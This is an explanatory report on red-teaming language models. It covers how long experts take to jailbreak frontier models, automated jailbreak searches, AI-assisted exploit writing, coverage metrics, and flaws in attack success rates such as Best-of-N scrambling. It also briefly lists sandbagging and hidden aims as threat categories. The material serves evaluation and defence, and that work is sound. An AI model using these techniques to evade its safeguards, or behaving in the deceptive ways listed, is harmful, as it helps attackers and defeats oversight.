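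The early version also refused many harmless requests, and a filter that blocks too much is harder to beat. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it automatically. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but required 23.7% more computation. These figures are encouraging, but automated tests are weaker evidence than thousands of hours of attempts by people seeking a cash reward.

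### From minutes to hours

Government testers have continued to break systems with layers like these. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a universal jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the later one took over seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. By the time of the report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

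Seven hours is enough to put off a casual user, but it is only one working day for an expert. The figure also comes from one of the most heavily defended domains, and the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of harmful request. Basic, widely available tricks still worked on some recent models.

Cyber safeguards show a similar pattern. In testing for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration error.

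The next model had stronger protection, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the model's release, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations, by contrast, produced no universal jailbreak on either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests weren't identical, since OpenAI kept changing the safeguards. On GPT-5.6, the institute's testers could also read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and immediately see how the filters labelled each attempt, which ordinary attackers can't do. Still, the most likely explanation is that these models resist simple combinations of known tricks but not new attacks that a skilled person can invent in a day. A red team that relied on public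 techniques would have judged the models far more secure than they were.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack with an agent can take dozens or hundreds of steps. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each step would get through 50 steps in a row only about 0.5% of the time, whereas one that works 99% of the time would do so about 60% of the time. The attacker can retry a refused step, but a run of blocked requests may lead the company to review or ban the account. Carrying out an attack is therefore much harder than getting a single bad reply, which many beginners can do.

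### Automated search

Developers now use computers to search for jailbreaks on a scale that no group of people could match. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of computing on one A100, a common AI chip. At an illustrative price of $1.50 an hour, this would cost about $1 million, thousands of times FAR.AI's estimates for Grok and Gemini.

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards working, it let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which would offer some protection against people who can't spot errors, but this one barely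 lowered their quality.

The fall from 10% to zero applies to one attack. The UK institute's experts found other attacks on the same system, so human testers were still needed after a very large automated search. The search may have made their job harder by removing the easiest jailbreaks to find, though nobody has published a comparison that would show this.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairings of an attacking model and a target model. More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If this continues to hold, testing a leading model properly will require an attacking model of roughly the same ability. Developers have one, but outside testers may only have access to weaker models.

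Capable models are not automatically safe. Using attacks from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted them. The money and effort a company put into its defenses seemed to matter much more. A capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a simpler filter monitoring it cannot.

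OpenAI has built an attacking model, GPT-Red, which learns new attacks by practising against other models and is especially good at prompt injection. The company used GPT-Red in both training and testing GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 98.2% on one fixed set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological harm, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with both models tested without their filters.

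The size of that improvement is partly due to OpenAI's choice of prompts, which attacking models had written specifically to beat earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognize one attacker's style.

Automated searches also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this work used about 200,000 A100-equivalent hours, counting only the attacked model's computing. Four private red-teaming firms then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required that an attack both get around the company's policies and leave the model able to do the task. This is a better result than on GPT-5.6, where firms working under somewhat different criteria found problems for OpenAI to fix.

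### Attacking software with an AI model

Fuzzers have long let people find crashes in programs without understanding much of the code. Turning a crash into a working attack, called an exploit, has usually taken years of training. In 2026 Anthropic reported that staff with no security training had run Claude Mythos Preview overnight and had exploits by morning.

An account like this shows that this is possible, but not how often it works. People at an AI company also know more than most about instructing an agent and noticing when it goes off course. Other tests show the trend better, though they measure models working alone rather than novices using them.

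According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of cybersecurity tasks suited to an apprentice. By 2025 they completed half, and one model could do some tasks that normally require ten years of experience. In April 2026 OpenAI reported the institute's results for GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed it in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and weak security, and the test assumed that the attacker was already inside.

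AI models became able to attack better-protected targets only a little later. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it said the model could find flaws and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened system by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published less than two months later, describes GPT-6 Astra finding unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combining them into an attack. Opening a file in the browser let the attacker run commands on the computer. Astra also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

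Experts led those assessments, so the results don't show what a beginner could have done with the same model. Astra had also scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it.

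For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, asked Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break into real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol. It succeeded on 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones, roughly double Sol's rates. Neither model solved any in the top category. Astra, left to work overnight on a difficult target, will therefore still fail more often than not.

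A beginner may not be able to tell whether an AI tool's finding is correct. If an exploit opens a locked system, the user can see that it works, which gives an unskilled person hacking software an advantage over one following a chemical recipe. But many AI findings only describe a possible flaw. An attacker may be unable to reach the code, or another part of the program may already prevent the attack. The model may also call a flaw critical when exploiting it would require already having control of the machine. Only someone who understands the system can correct these mistakes.

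AI moves some of the skilled work from finding flaws to checking them, which was already a large part of open contests such as Hack the Pentagon. A red team that uses AI to test software should require human validation, as the CVE Program does in its trial. It should count a flaw only after someone has confirmed that it can be exploited and what an attacker would gain.

### The two kinds of skill become linked

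Someone who wants a leading model to write an exploit usually has to get past its safeguards. OpenAI measured the effect of these safeguards by comparing Astra's ordinary settings with Daybreak Blue, a less restricted version for vetted defenders. On tasks that required a proof of concept, a small program showing that a flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% under the ordinary settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. On tasks that imitated a red team's attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

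For an unskilled attacker, breaking into a well-protected program with Astra thus depends partly on jailbreaking the model. It mostly refuses to help without a universal jailbreak for cyber requests, which could give the attacker something close to an expert's help. Software red teams therefore have a reason to care about language-model safeguards even if their own organization doesn't use a chatbot.

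An attacker can also avoid the best safeguards. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. So far, then, AI seems to have made ordinary attacks available to more people but has not yet made advanced attacks common.

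### Where beginners can still succeed

Beginners can still find failures that no special filter targets. The strongest safeguards cover a few subjects, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They don't cover invented facts, stereotypes or bad advice, which novices and crowdworkers in earlier studies were good at finding. Even within a protected subject, the UK AI Security Institute saw some models answer certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A red team can leave this sort of testing to a large and varied group of people.

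Beginners can also get past the safeguards on open-weight models. Simple techniques can cheaply remove a model's refusal training, and anyone running the model on their own computer can switch off the filters around it. People who can't do this themselves can use a copy that somebody else has altered. The developer can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded.

On the best-protected models, finding a universal jailbreak for weapons or cyber requests now takes an expert, usually with a new idea. Once the expert publishes it, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. The time experts need is therefore a better guide to how often new jailbreaks will appear than to how many people will be able to use them. Because finding these jailbreaks takes expertise, a red team made up only of beginners can't give much reassurance about these models, however many attempts it makes.

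The protection may also be temporary, because an attacker no longer needs to break a closed model's safeguard once an open model has the same dangerous ability. In its trends report, the institute put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. In the meantime, a safeguard that takes an expert to break can delay the spread of that ability and give defenders time to prepare.

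## Measuring what a red team has covered

The reassurance a red-teaming campaign gives depends on what the team tried as well as how skilled it was. Software testers have a standard measure of what they have tried called code coverage, which is the fraction of a program that ran during the tests. People who test language models have no comparable total, so they have to list things to test and measure their progress against that list.

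### Code coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of possible choices that occurred at the points where the program chooses between actions. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that some test followed.

The short program below splits a restaurant bill. If it is somebody's birthday, that person doesn't pay.

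```
def share(bill, people, birthday):
    payers = people
    if birthday:
        payers = people - 1
    return bill / payers
```

Suppose a tester enters a bill of $90 for four people, one of whom has a birthday. The program correctly answers $30, and this single test runs every line. A second test without a birthday gives $22.50 and takes the other branch, so line, branch and path coverage all reach 100%. But the program still crashes when someone eats alone on their birthday, because the number of payers is then zero and the program tries to divide by it. Both tests ran the line that does this division, but never with zero payers.

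Research on real programs has found a similar gap between coverage and bug detection. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial bugs each suite caught. Larger suites covered more code and caught more bugs. But among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was only low to moderate, and stricter measures of coverage predicted the number of bugs caught no better than simple ones.

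Coverage is a somewhat better measure for fuzzers. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between coverage and the number of bugs found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage didn't reliably give the same order as ranking them by bugs found.

Code coverage is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the tests ran only 40% of the lines, the tester has learned almost nothing about the other 60%, but there may still be plenty of bugs even when the tests ran every line.

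### Neuron coverage

A language model runs nearly the same code on every prompt, so a single question about the weather would score close to 100% on code coverage. Researchers therefore tried measuring coverage by the numbers passing through the model, which do differ between prompts.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the many small units in a neural network, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives. The measure is

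neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeded a threshold in at least one test / all neurons

DeepXplore showed that a handful of inputs could run all of a network's code while leaving most of its neurons below the activation threshold. It then searched for inputs that activated more neurons and also made similar networks disagree. The search found thousands of errors, including cases where a driving model would have steered into a guardrail.

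Later work cast doubt on whether raising neuron coverage helps tests find defects. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests designed to raise it. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks toward a narrower range of answers.

These experiments mostly used networks that process images, which are far smaller than today's language models, but the likely explanation applies to both. Programmers write a line of code to do a particular job, whereas a neuron can contribute to many unrelated behaviours, and most behaviours depend on many neurons. Activating a neuron therefore doesn't mean that a test has checked anything in particular. The threshold for counting a neuron as activated is also arbitrary, and lowering it raises coverage. Outside testers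 also can't see the neurons of a model that runs on its developer's servers.

### Grids of categories

Red teams measure coverage by dividing possible failures into categories and counting the categories they have tested. They usually use a grid, where one axis might list harms and another attack techniques. Further axes can cover languages, conversation length, types of user and parts of the system. Rainbow Teaming, an automated method described by Damianakis and Psounis (2026) in *AUTOPI*, searches for an attack to fill each cell in a grid of risk categories and attack styles.

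Grids quickly become too large to fill. A grid of 14 harms, 34 techniques, 8 languages, 3 conversation lengths, 4 types of user and 5 system parts has 228,480 cells. A hundred attempts per cell would total nearly 23 million.

When there are too many combinations to test, software testers often use pairwise testing, in which every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. Here that would take at least 476 tests, one for each pairing of a harm and a technique. Each test also sets a language, a conversation length and other values, so the same tests can cover other pairs. Pairwise testing takes far fewer tests than trying every combination, but it can miss a failure that needs three particular values at once, such as a certain harm, technique and language.

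The result also depends on how the team defines its categories. Suppose a red team uses four harms and three techniques, which makes 12 cells.

| Harm | Role-play | Translation | Gradual build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Failure | No failure | Failure |
| Fraud | Failure | Failure | No failure |
| Hate speech | No failure | Not tried | Not tried |
| Self-harm advice | No failure | No failure | Not tried |

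The team has tried 9 of the 12 cells, so its coverage is 75%. Suppose all its weapons prompts were about explosives, and a reviewer splits the weapons row into explosive, chemical and biological weapons. The grid grows to 18 cells, the team has still tried 9, and coverage falls to 50%. If the reviewer instead merges the hate speech and self-harm advice rows, the grid shrinks to 9 cells. The team has tried 8 of them, so coverage rises to 89%.

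All three percentages describe the same tests. Here 50% is the most informative, because it shows that the testers never asked about chemical or biological weapons. But finer categories aren't always better, since the reviewer could keep splitting explosives by type of device until coverage was close to zero. A sensible rule is to split a category where the model's safeguards are likely to differ. By that rule, biology should have its own row, because Grok 4.5 resisted jailbreaks much better there in FAR.AI's tests.

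Published coverage figures also depend on how finely attacks are classified. Damianakis and Psounis divide prompt injection into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In one experiment, their attacking system succeeded in all six classes, 31 of the techniques and 78 of the sub-techniques, so its coverage was 100%, 91% or 59%, depending on which level is counted. Comparison is even harder between different lists, since 80% of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks for jailbreaks would mean something quite different from 80% of the 34 injection techniques.

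A team can avoid some of this trouble by setting the grid before testing starts and publishing it with the results. It should also report the number of attempts in each cell, because a single prompt marks a cell as tried but can easily miss a rare failure.

### Three published measures

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, define coverage over safety policies and languages. Each policy describes a whole class of harmful replies, such as privacy violations. With P policies and L languages, the formula is

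coverage = (1 / PL) × Σ [x > N]

Here x is the number of different successful prompts that the attacking system finds for one policy in one language. A prompt doesn't count if it is too similar to an earlier success, judged by the pairs of neighbouring words they share. The bracket equals 1 if x is greater than N and 0 otherwise, and Σ adds the brackets for every combination of policy and language. The standard setting allows 10,000 attempts per combination and sets N at 1,000, so a combination counts only if more than 10% of attempts succeed.

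The grid crosses 14 policies with 8 languages, giving 112 cells, but the main experiments used only the 14 policies in English. In those experiments, a prompt counted as successful only if it produced an unsafe reply five times out of five.

The high threshold suits a developer who wants to find the policies that a model breaks often, but it is a poor fit for rare, severe harms. A model that gave usable weapons instructions in response to 900 of 10,000 prompts would score zero in that cell.

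For AUTOPI, Damianakis and Psounis use a much lower bar:

coverage = technique categories with at least one successful injection / all technique categories

The system uses a language model to write an injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If an injection fails, a judge explains why, and the system tries several variants of it. A separate procedure then labels each successful injection by the technique its text uses, because the model may not have used the one it was asked for. To save money, the system stops at the first success in each scenario, so the order in which it tries techniques affects which ones get credit.

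Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count six threat categories. These are gaming a metric, signs of hidden aims, leaking data, deliberate underperformance, misusing tools and giving plausible but faulty reasoning. Their formula is

coverage = (1 / k) × Σ [highest score in category j > τⱼ]

where k is 6 and τⱼ is the score at which a reply counts as a failure in category j. An automated detector gives the scores. One high-scoring reply is enough to fill a category, which makes the measure sensitive to false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, 167 prompts in one category (a sixth of the system's limit of 1,000) would have an 81% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Expert checks are therefore essential, and Wei and colleagues used them.

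Six categories are also too few to distinguish good methods from mediocre ones. On the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, standard attack templates found 18 validated flaws, an earlier automated method found 23 and the new system found 47, but each covered all six categories.

The measure was more useful when Wei and colleagues turned off the rule that made their system spread its search. The system still found 44 flaws, nearly as many as before, but they fell into only two categories, a narrowing that the total alone would not have shown.

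### Cells tried and cells broken

All three formulas count successes, so "coverage" is a slightly misleading name. As Hu and colleagues note, the share of cells with a success goes up when the red team improves, but also when the model gets worse. Their results and those from AUTOPI show how large both effects can be.

| Attacking system | Target model | Cells with enough successes |
|---|---|---|
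| Hu and colleagues, before training the attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 of 14 policies |
| Hu and colleagues, after training the attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 14 policies |
| Hu and colleagues, before training the attacker | Mistral 7B | 11 of 14 policies |
| AUTOPI | Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 34 techniques |
| AUTOPI | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 of 34 techniques |

Hu and colleagues' system attacked all 14 policies every time. The score on Llama rose from 9 to 13 because the attacker got better, and the score on Mistral was higher than the first score on Llama because Mistral was easier to attack.

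The fall from 31 techniques to 9 in the AUTOPI results likewise doesn't mean that the system tested Claude Haiku 5.5 less broadly. The count includes only techniques that succeeded, so it would be zero for a perfectly secure model, however thorough the red team. The system broke only 6 of 97 scenarios with Haiku, and in the other 91 it worked through its list of sub-techniques without success. The drop is also partly due to the test conditions, since Qwen faced 949 scenarios and the labelling rules for Haiku were stricter.

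Counting successes is reasonable for comparing several attackers on one fixed model, which is how Damianakis and Psounis mainly use it, but it doesn't show the public how thoroughly a company tested a product. Suppose two teams use the same 12-cell grid. One tries all 12 cells and succeeds in 3, while the other tries only 3 and succeeds in all of them. Both have successes in 25% of the grid, but the first team has found a fairly resistant model and the second has left nine cells untested.

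A report should therefore give two figures:

- cells tried / all cells
- cells broken / cells tried

The first team's figures are 100% and 25%, and the second's are 25% and 100%. For the grid of weapons, fraud and other harms, the figures are 75% (9 of 12) and 44% (4 of 9). Only the first figure, the share of cells tried, is what software testers mean by coverage.

When a model writes the attacks, a team needs to take some care in counting the cells it has tried. If the team asks for a fictional framing and the model writes an appeal to authority, that prompt doesn't test fictional framing. The team should label failed prompts by what they contain, as AUTOPI does for successful ones.

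### Diversity and novelty

A red team can also break many cells with basically one trick. Damianakis and Psounis compared AUTOPI with Climbing the Hill, a system its developers had trained to succeed as often as possible. With equal computing budgets, Climbing the Hill broke 84.1% of the scenarios on Qwen and AUTOPI broke 42.9%. But even with more attempts than that budget allowed, Climbing the Hill used only 21 of the 34 techniques in its successful attempts, while AUTOPI used 31. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attempts contained an appeal to authority.

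This comparison somewhat favours AUTOPI, because the researchers built the system from the same list of techniques that they used to score it. They ran two checks for this bias. When they compared equal samples of 98 successes, AUTOPI's lead shrank, with an average of 22.9 techniques against 16.5 for Climbing the Hill and 20.4 for a third system, PIMiner. When they measured how different the attacks were from one another without using the list, PIMiner did as well as AUTOPI or better, except in the harder scenarios that a standard attack couldn't break. AUTOPI's attacks do seem more varied, but the difference is smaller than in the headline figures.

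Variety matters partly because a model is only as secure as its weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, making planted text look like a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently didn't use it enough.

Developers also train models on the attacks that red teams find. In one experiment, adding attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training data slightly raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack, from 25.7% to 30.7%.

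There are several ways to put a number on variety. One is the Jaccard distance between the sets of techniques, A and B, that two attacks use:

distance = 1 − (techniques in both A and B / techniques in A or B)

If one attack combines an appeal to authority with urgency, and another combines an appeal to authority with translation, they share one of three techniques, so the distance between them is about 0.67. Across pairs of successful attacks, the distance averaged 0.75 for AUTOPI and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. Part of this gap arises because AUTOPI's attacks use fewer techniques, and such attacks tend to overlap less.

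Another way to measure coverage is to count topics. Hu and colleagues take up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy, convert each to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar ones by program. At first, their trained attacker succeeded on 13 policies and produced about 182 topics per policy. After they removed near-duplicates from its training examples, it succeeded on 12 policies but produced about 346 topics. That is probably a good tradeoff for a team that wants material to train a safer model.

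They also measure fidelity, or how closely the prompts resemble those of real users, because an attacking system can raise its success rate with strange text that no customer would type. Improving fidelity tended to reduce the number of topics the prompts covered. A team therefore has to choose between looking for as many kinds of failure as possible and looking for the ones customers are likely to meet.

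Wei and colleagues add novelty and reproducibility. Novelty reflects how far a flaw differs from those in public benchmarks and reports, and reproducibility reflects how consistently it recurs in repeated trials. Experts rate each flaw from 1 to 10 on severity (S), breadth (B), novelty (N) and reproducibility (R), and the system combines the ratings:

score = 0.4S + 0.2B + 0.2N + 0.2R

The separate ratings are useful, but the combined score can mislead. Wei and colleagues class a flaw as high-severity if its combined score is at least 7. Suppose a dangerous flaw gets 9 for severity, 5 for breadth and 8 for reproducibility. It scores 7.4 if it is fairly new (6 for novelty) but 6.6 if it is well known (2 for novelty), so it counts as high-severity only when it is new. Yet a well-known flaw is often more dangerous, because more people can use it. Novelty is a better measure of how much a red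 team has added to existing knowledge than of how urgently a developer should act.

### Which parts of a system researchers test

A red team can fill every cell in a grid of harms and techniques and still leave most of the product untested, because all its prompts may go through the chat window. *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (Sinha, Lucassen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) examines how common this is by reviewing 99 papers on red-teaming AI and 69 on red-teaming conventional computer systems.

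*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper by most of the same researchers, reports which stages of a red-team exercise each group of papers mentioned. All 99 AI papers described attacking an AI component, but none reported these four stages:

- pre-engagement, when the team and its client agree on goals, scope and rules
- scanning the target to find out what it consists of
- analyzing possible vulnerabilities to choose which to attack
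- exploiting the conventional software

The security papers covered more of the stages than the language-model papers did, but none described a team exploiting an AI component, which language-model red teams did routinely.

Language model red-teaming lacks the pre-engagement stage in which a security team and its client write down what the exercise includes. Without that written scope, there is no total from which to calculate the share covered.

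Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services, summarises the review in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. It reports that 93 of the 99 AI studies looked only at direct prompts. About 5% examined the databases from which a model retrieves documents, 1% examined training data and none examined the infrastructure that runs the model. Adversa AI also puts jailbreaking at 85% of AI red-teaming, without explaining why this differs from the figure for direct prompts, so the overall focus on prompts is more reliable than the exact share.

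Adversa AI lists networks, applications, physical access, social engineering, wireless systems and mobile devices among the targets of conventional red teams. A customer-service chatbot has many of the same weak points. An attacker could plant false answers in its FAQ database or trick an employee into giving access to the admin panel.

The review is good evidence that published research is narrow, but weaker evidence about what companies do. Many academic papers introduce a single attack method and have no client to agree on rules with. Companies' broader exercises, such as Google's simulated model thefts, seldom become research papers. The review also predates much of the research on agents, including AUTOPI, which attacks through planted text rather than direct prompts.

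Tools help explain the concentration on prompts, since most automated tools for AI red-teaming send prompts and score the replies. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* points out that such tools can't find a way to bypass a model's safeguards entirely, and can't decide which kinds of failure a team should look for. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares choosing tools to equipping a team to test a bank's security. Lockpicks are essential for testing the doors, but they could make employees suspicious of a tester trying to talk their way in. A team that starts with a convenient tool may end up with a grid of only what that tool can test.

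### What practitioners say they miss

The 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* build or use sets of prompts for red-teaming. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so their answers mainly describe academic practice. Several considered coverage one of the most important goals of red-teaming, but their accounts suggest that much of it depends on other people's decisions.

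Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and usually took over the categories of harm that came with them. One of them considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy. That is 100% coverage of the taxonomy, but it doesn't show that the taxonomy includes every important harm. Another focused on illegal activities because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. This may well be right, but a reader who sees only the final percentage wouldn't know about that choice.

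Researchers who created their own categories made similar judgements. One team studying prejudice collected a list of stigmas and kept those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. A model could do well on the resulting test and still repeat prejudices that are common elsewhere.

Large datasets can also be less varied than their size suggests. One researcher said that a popular collection of over 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few. Another found that many prompts in a different dataset differed only superficially. With either dataset, a team that counted prompts, or even labelled actions, would overestimate its coverage.

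The most common gap was conversation length. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single prompts, although a model may refuse an openly harmful request and later give the same information to someone who approaches the subject gradually. Adding conversation length to a grid would at least show this gap.

Languages are harder to represent in a grid. One researcher asked a model in English and in Chinese whether long use of a mobile phone affects eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Separate columns for English and Chinese would show this difference. But another researcher found that a model that is safe in each language can fail when a single sentence switches between several, and a grid with one language per column has no column for such sentences.

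One team defined 22 categories before it began testing, while another collected real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and then sorted them into six types of risk. Setting categories in advance lets a team say what share of them it has tried, but it can exclude harms nobody expected. Sorting afterwards can reveal those harms, but it relies more on the researchers' judgement and leaves no list of what they failed to try.

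A red team can combine a fixed grid with open-ended testing by setting the grid in advance, giving some testers no categories, and recording how many of their findings don't fit the grid. If most fit, the grid is probably adequate for the kinds of failure those testers can find. If many don't, the grid needs new rows, and the team's earlier coverage figure was too high.

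## What an attack success rate measures

Many red teams publish no grid and report only the attack success rate. Like a count of broken cells, this rate doesn't show how broadly the team tested. If 80 of 200 requests succeed, the rate is 40% whether the requests covered one kind of harm or ten.

People mostly use the rate for comparisons, such as judging whether one model is safer than another or which jailbreak is strongest. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue that published rates often can't support such conclusions.

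### What the number estimates

They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the old one. These figures matter to doctors because they estimate how future patients will do. If the 65% were the survival rate after two years and the 40% the rate after three, nobody could conclude that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part.

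An attack success rate is also an estimate of the chance that a certain kind of attack will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues define that chance by the criteria for success, the distribution of goals (which harmful requests the attacker might make, and how often), and the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources. A tester must also decide how to combine several tries at one goal into a single verdict.

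Two rates are comparable if the chances they estimate are worth comparing and each test measures its own chance accurately. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate don't meet the first requirement, because they cover different periods. A test doesn't meet the second if, for example, the judge misreads one model's replies.

The name adds to the confusion, because an "attack" success rate is usually the share of goals achieved. Some rates are instead the share of attempts that succeed. Dziemian (2026), for example, reports rates over all of the more than 272,000 attempts in a Gray Swan competition on prompt injection. If attackers make 100 attempts at each of ten goals, succeed exactly once at each of five and fail at the rest, they have succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and achieved 50% of goals.

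### Best of 392 against one try

A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues contains one of the comparisons between unlike things that Chouldechova and colleagues found. It reported that a new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests to the model Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established attack called GCG succeeded on 31%.

GCG adds a string of characters to the request. It refined the string over 500 steps, and the researchers then collected one reply per request. The new method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It collected eight replies with each of 49 settings, then used a scoring model to choose the most harmful of the 392. If a request has only a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the strings from its intermediate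 steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings mattered by collecting 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. One setting was temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single try stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

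This happened because a higher temperature made success less likely for many requests but moved others from practically no chance to a small one. With 49 tries, a 5% chance per try becomes a 92% chance overall. The new method therefore owed most of its advantage to combining randomness with many tries. (On the smaller 7B model, the single-try rate did rise more clearly with temperature.)

Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries with each but only one try with the unaltered request. The best jailbreak scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. Chouldechova's team sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

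Llama 2 dates from 2023, and repeating a request is much less effective against recent models. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI sent 360 harmful requests ten times each without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15. The jailbreaks FAR.AI found for Grok and Gemini were therefore far more effective than repetition alone.

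### The same average, different models

The earlier calculation for repeating a prompt, written for any chance of success p and any number of independent tries k, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula applies to a single goal, so using a model's average rate in it can give a badly wrong answer. Attacks on each of the three imaginary models below have an average success rate of 1% on the first try.

| How the model fails | Goals achieved after 1 try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
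|---|---|---|---|
| On every goal, 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| On half the goals, 2% of the time | 1% | 9% | 43% |
| On one goal in a hundred, every time | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one try per goal can't distinguish these models. A persistent attacker can eventually achieve almost any goal against the first model, but only one in a hundred against the third.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) shows how much persistence can raise an attack's success rate. The program it describes makes random changes to a request, such as scrambling or capitalizing letters, and keeps sending new versions until one draws a harmful reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, complied with 0.6% of the 159 test requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 altered versions and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, trying 100 versions of each request cost $9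 and succeeded on half the requests.

The success rate depended on the random changes as well as the number of tries. After 500 tries, success rates on three models were 3.5 to 22 times as high when the researchers randomly changed the request as when they repeated it unaltered. But when they sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues found that success roughly followed a power law, growing much more slowly than the formula for a single goal would suggest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the same data. Success did follow the formula on each individual request, but a small share of very resistant requests held back the average because attacks on them kept failing long after attacks on the easy ones had succeeded.

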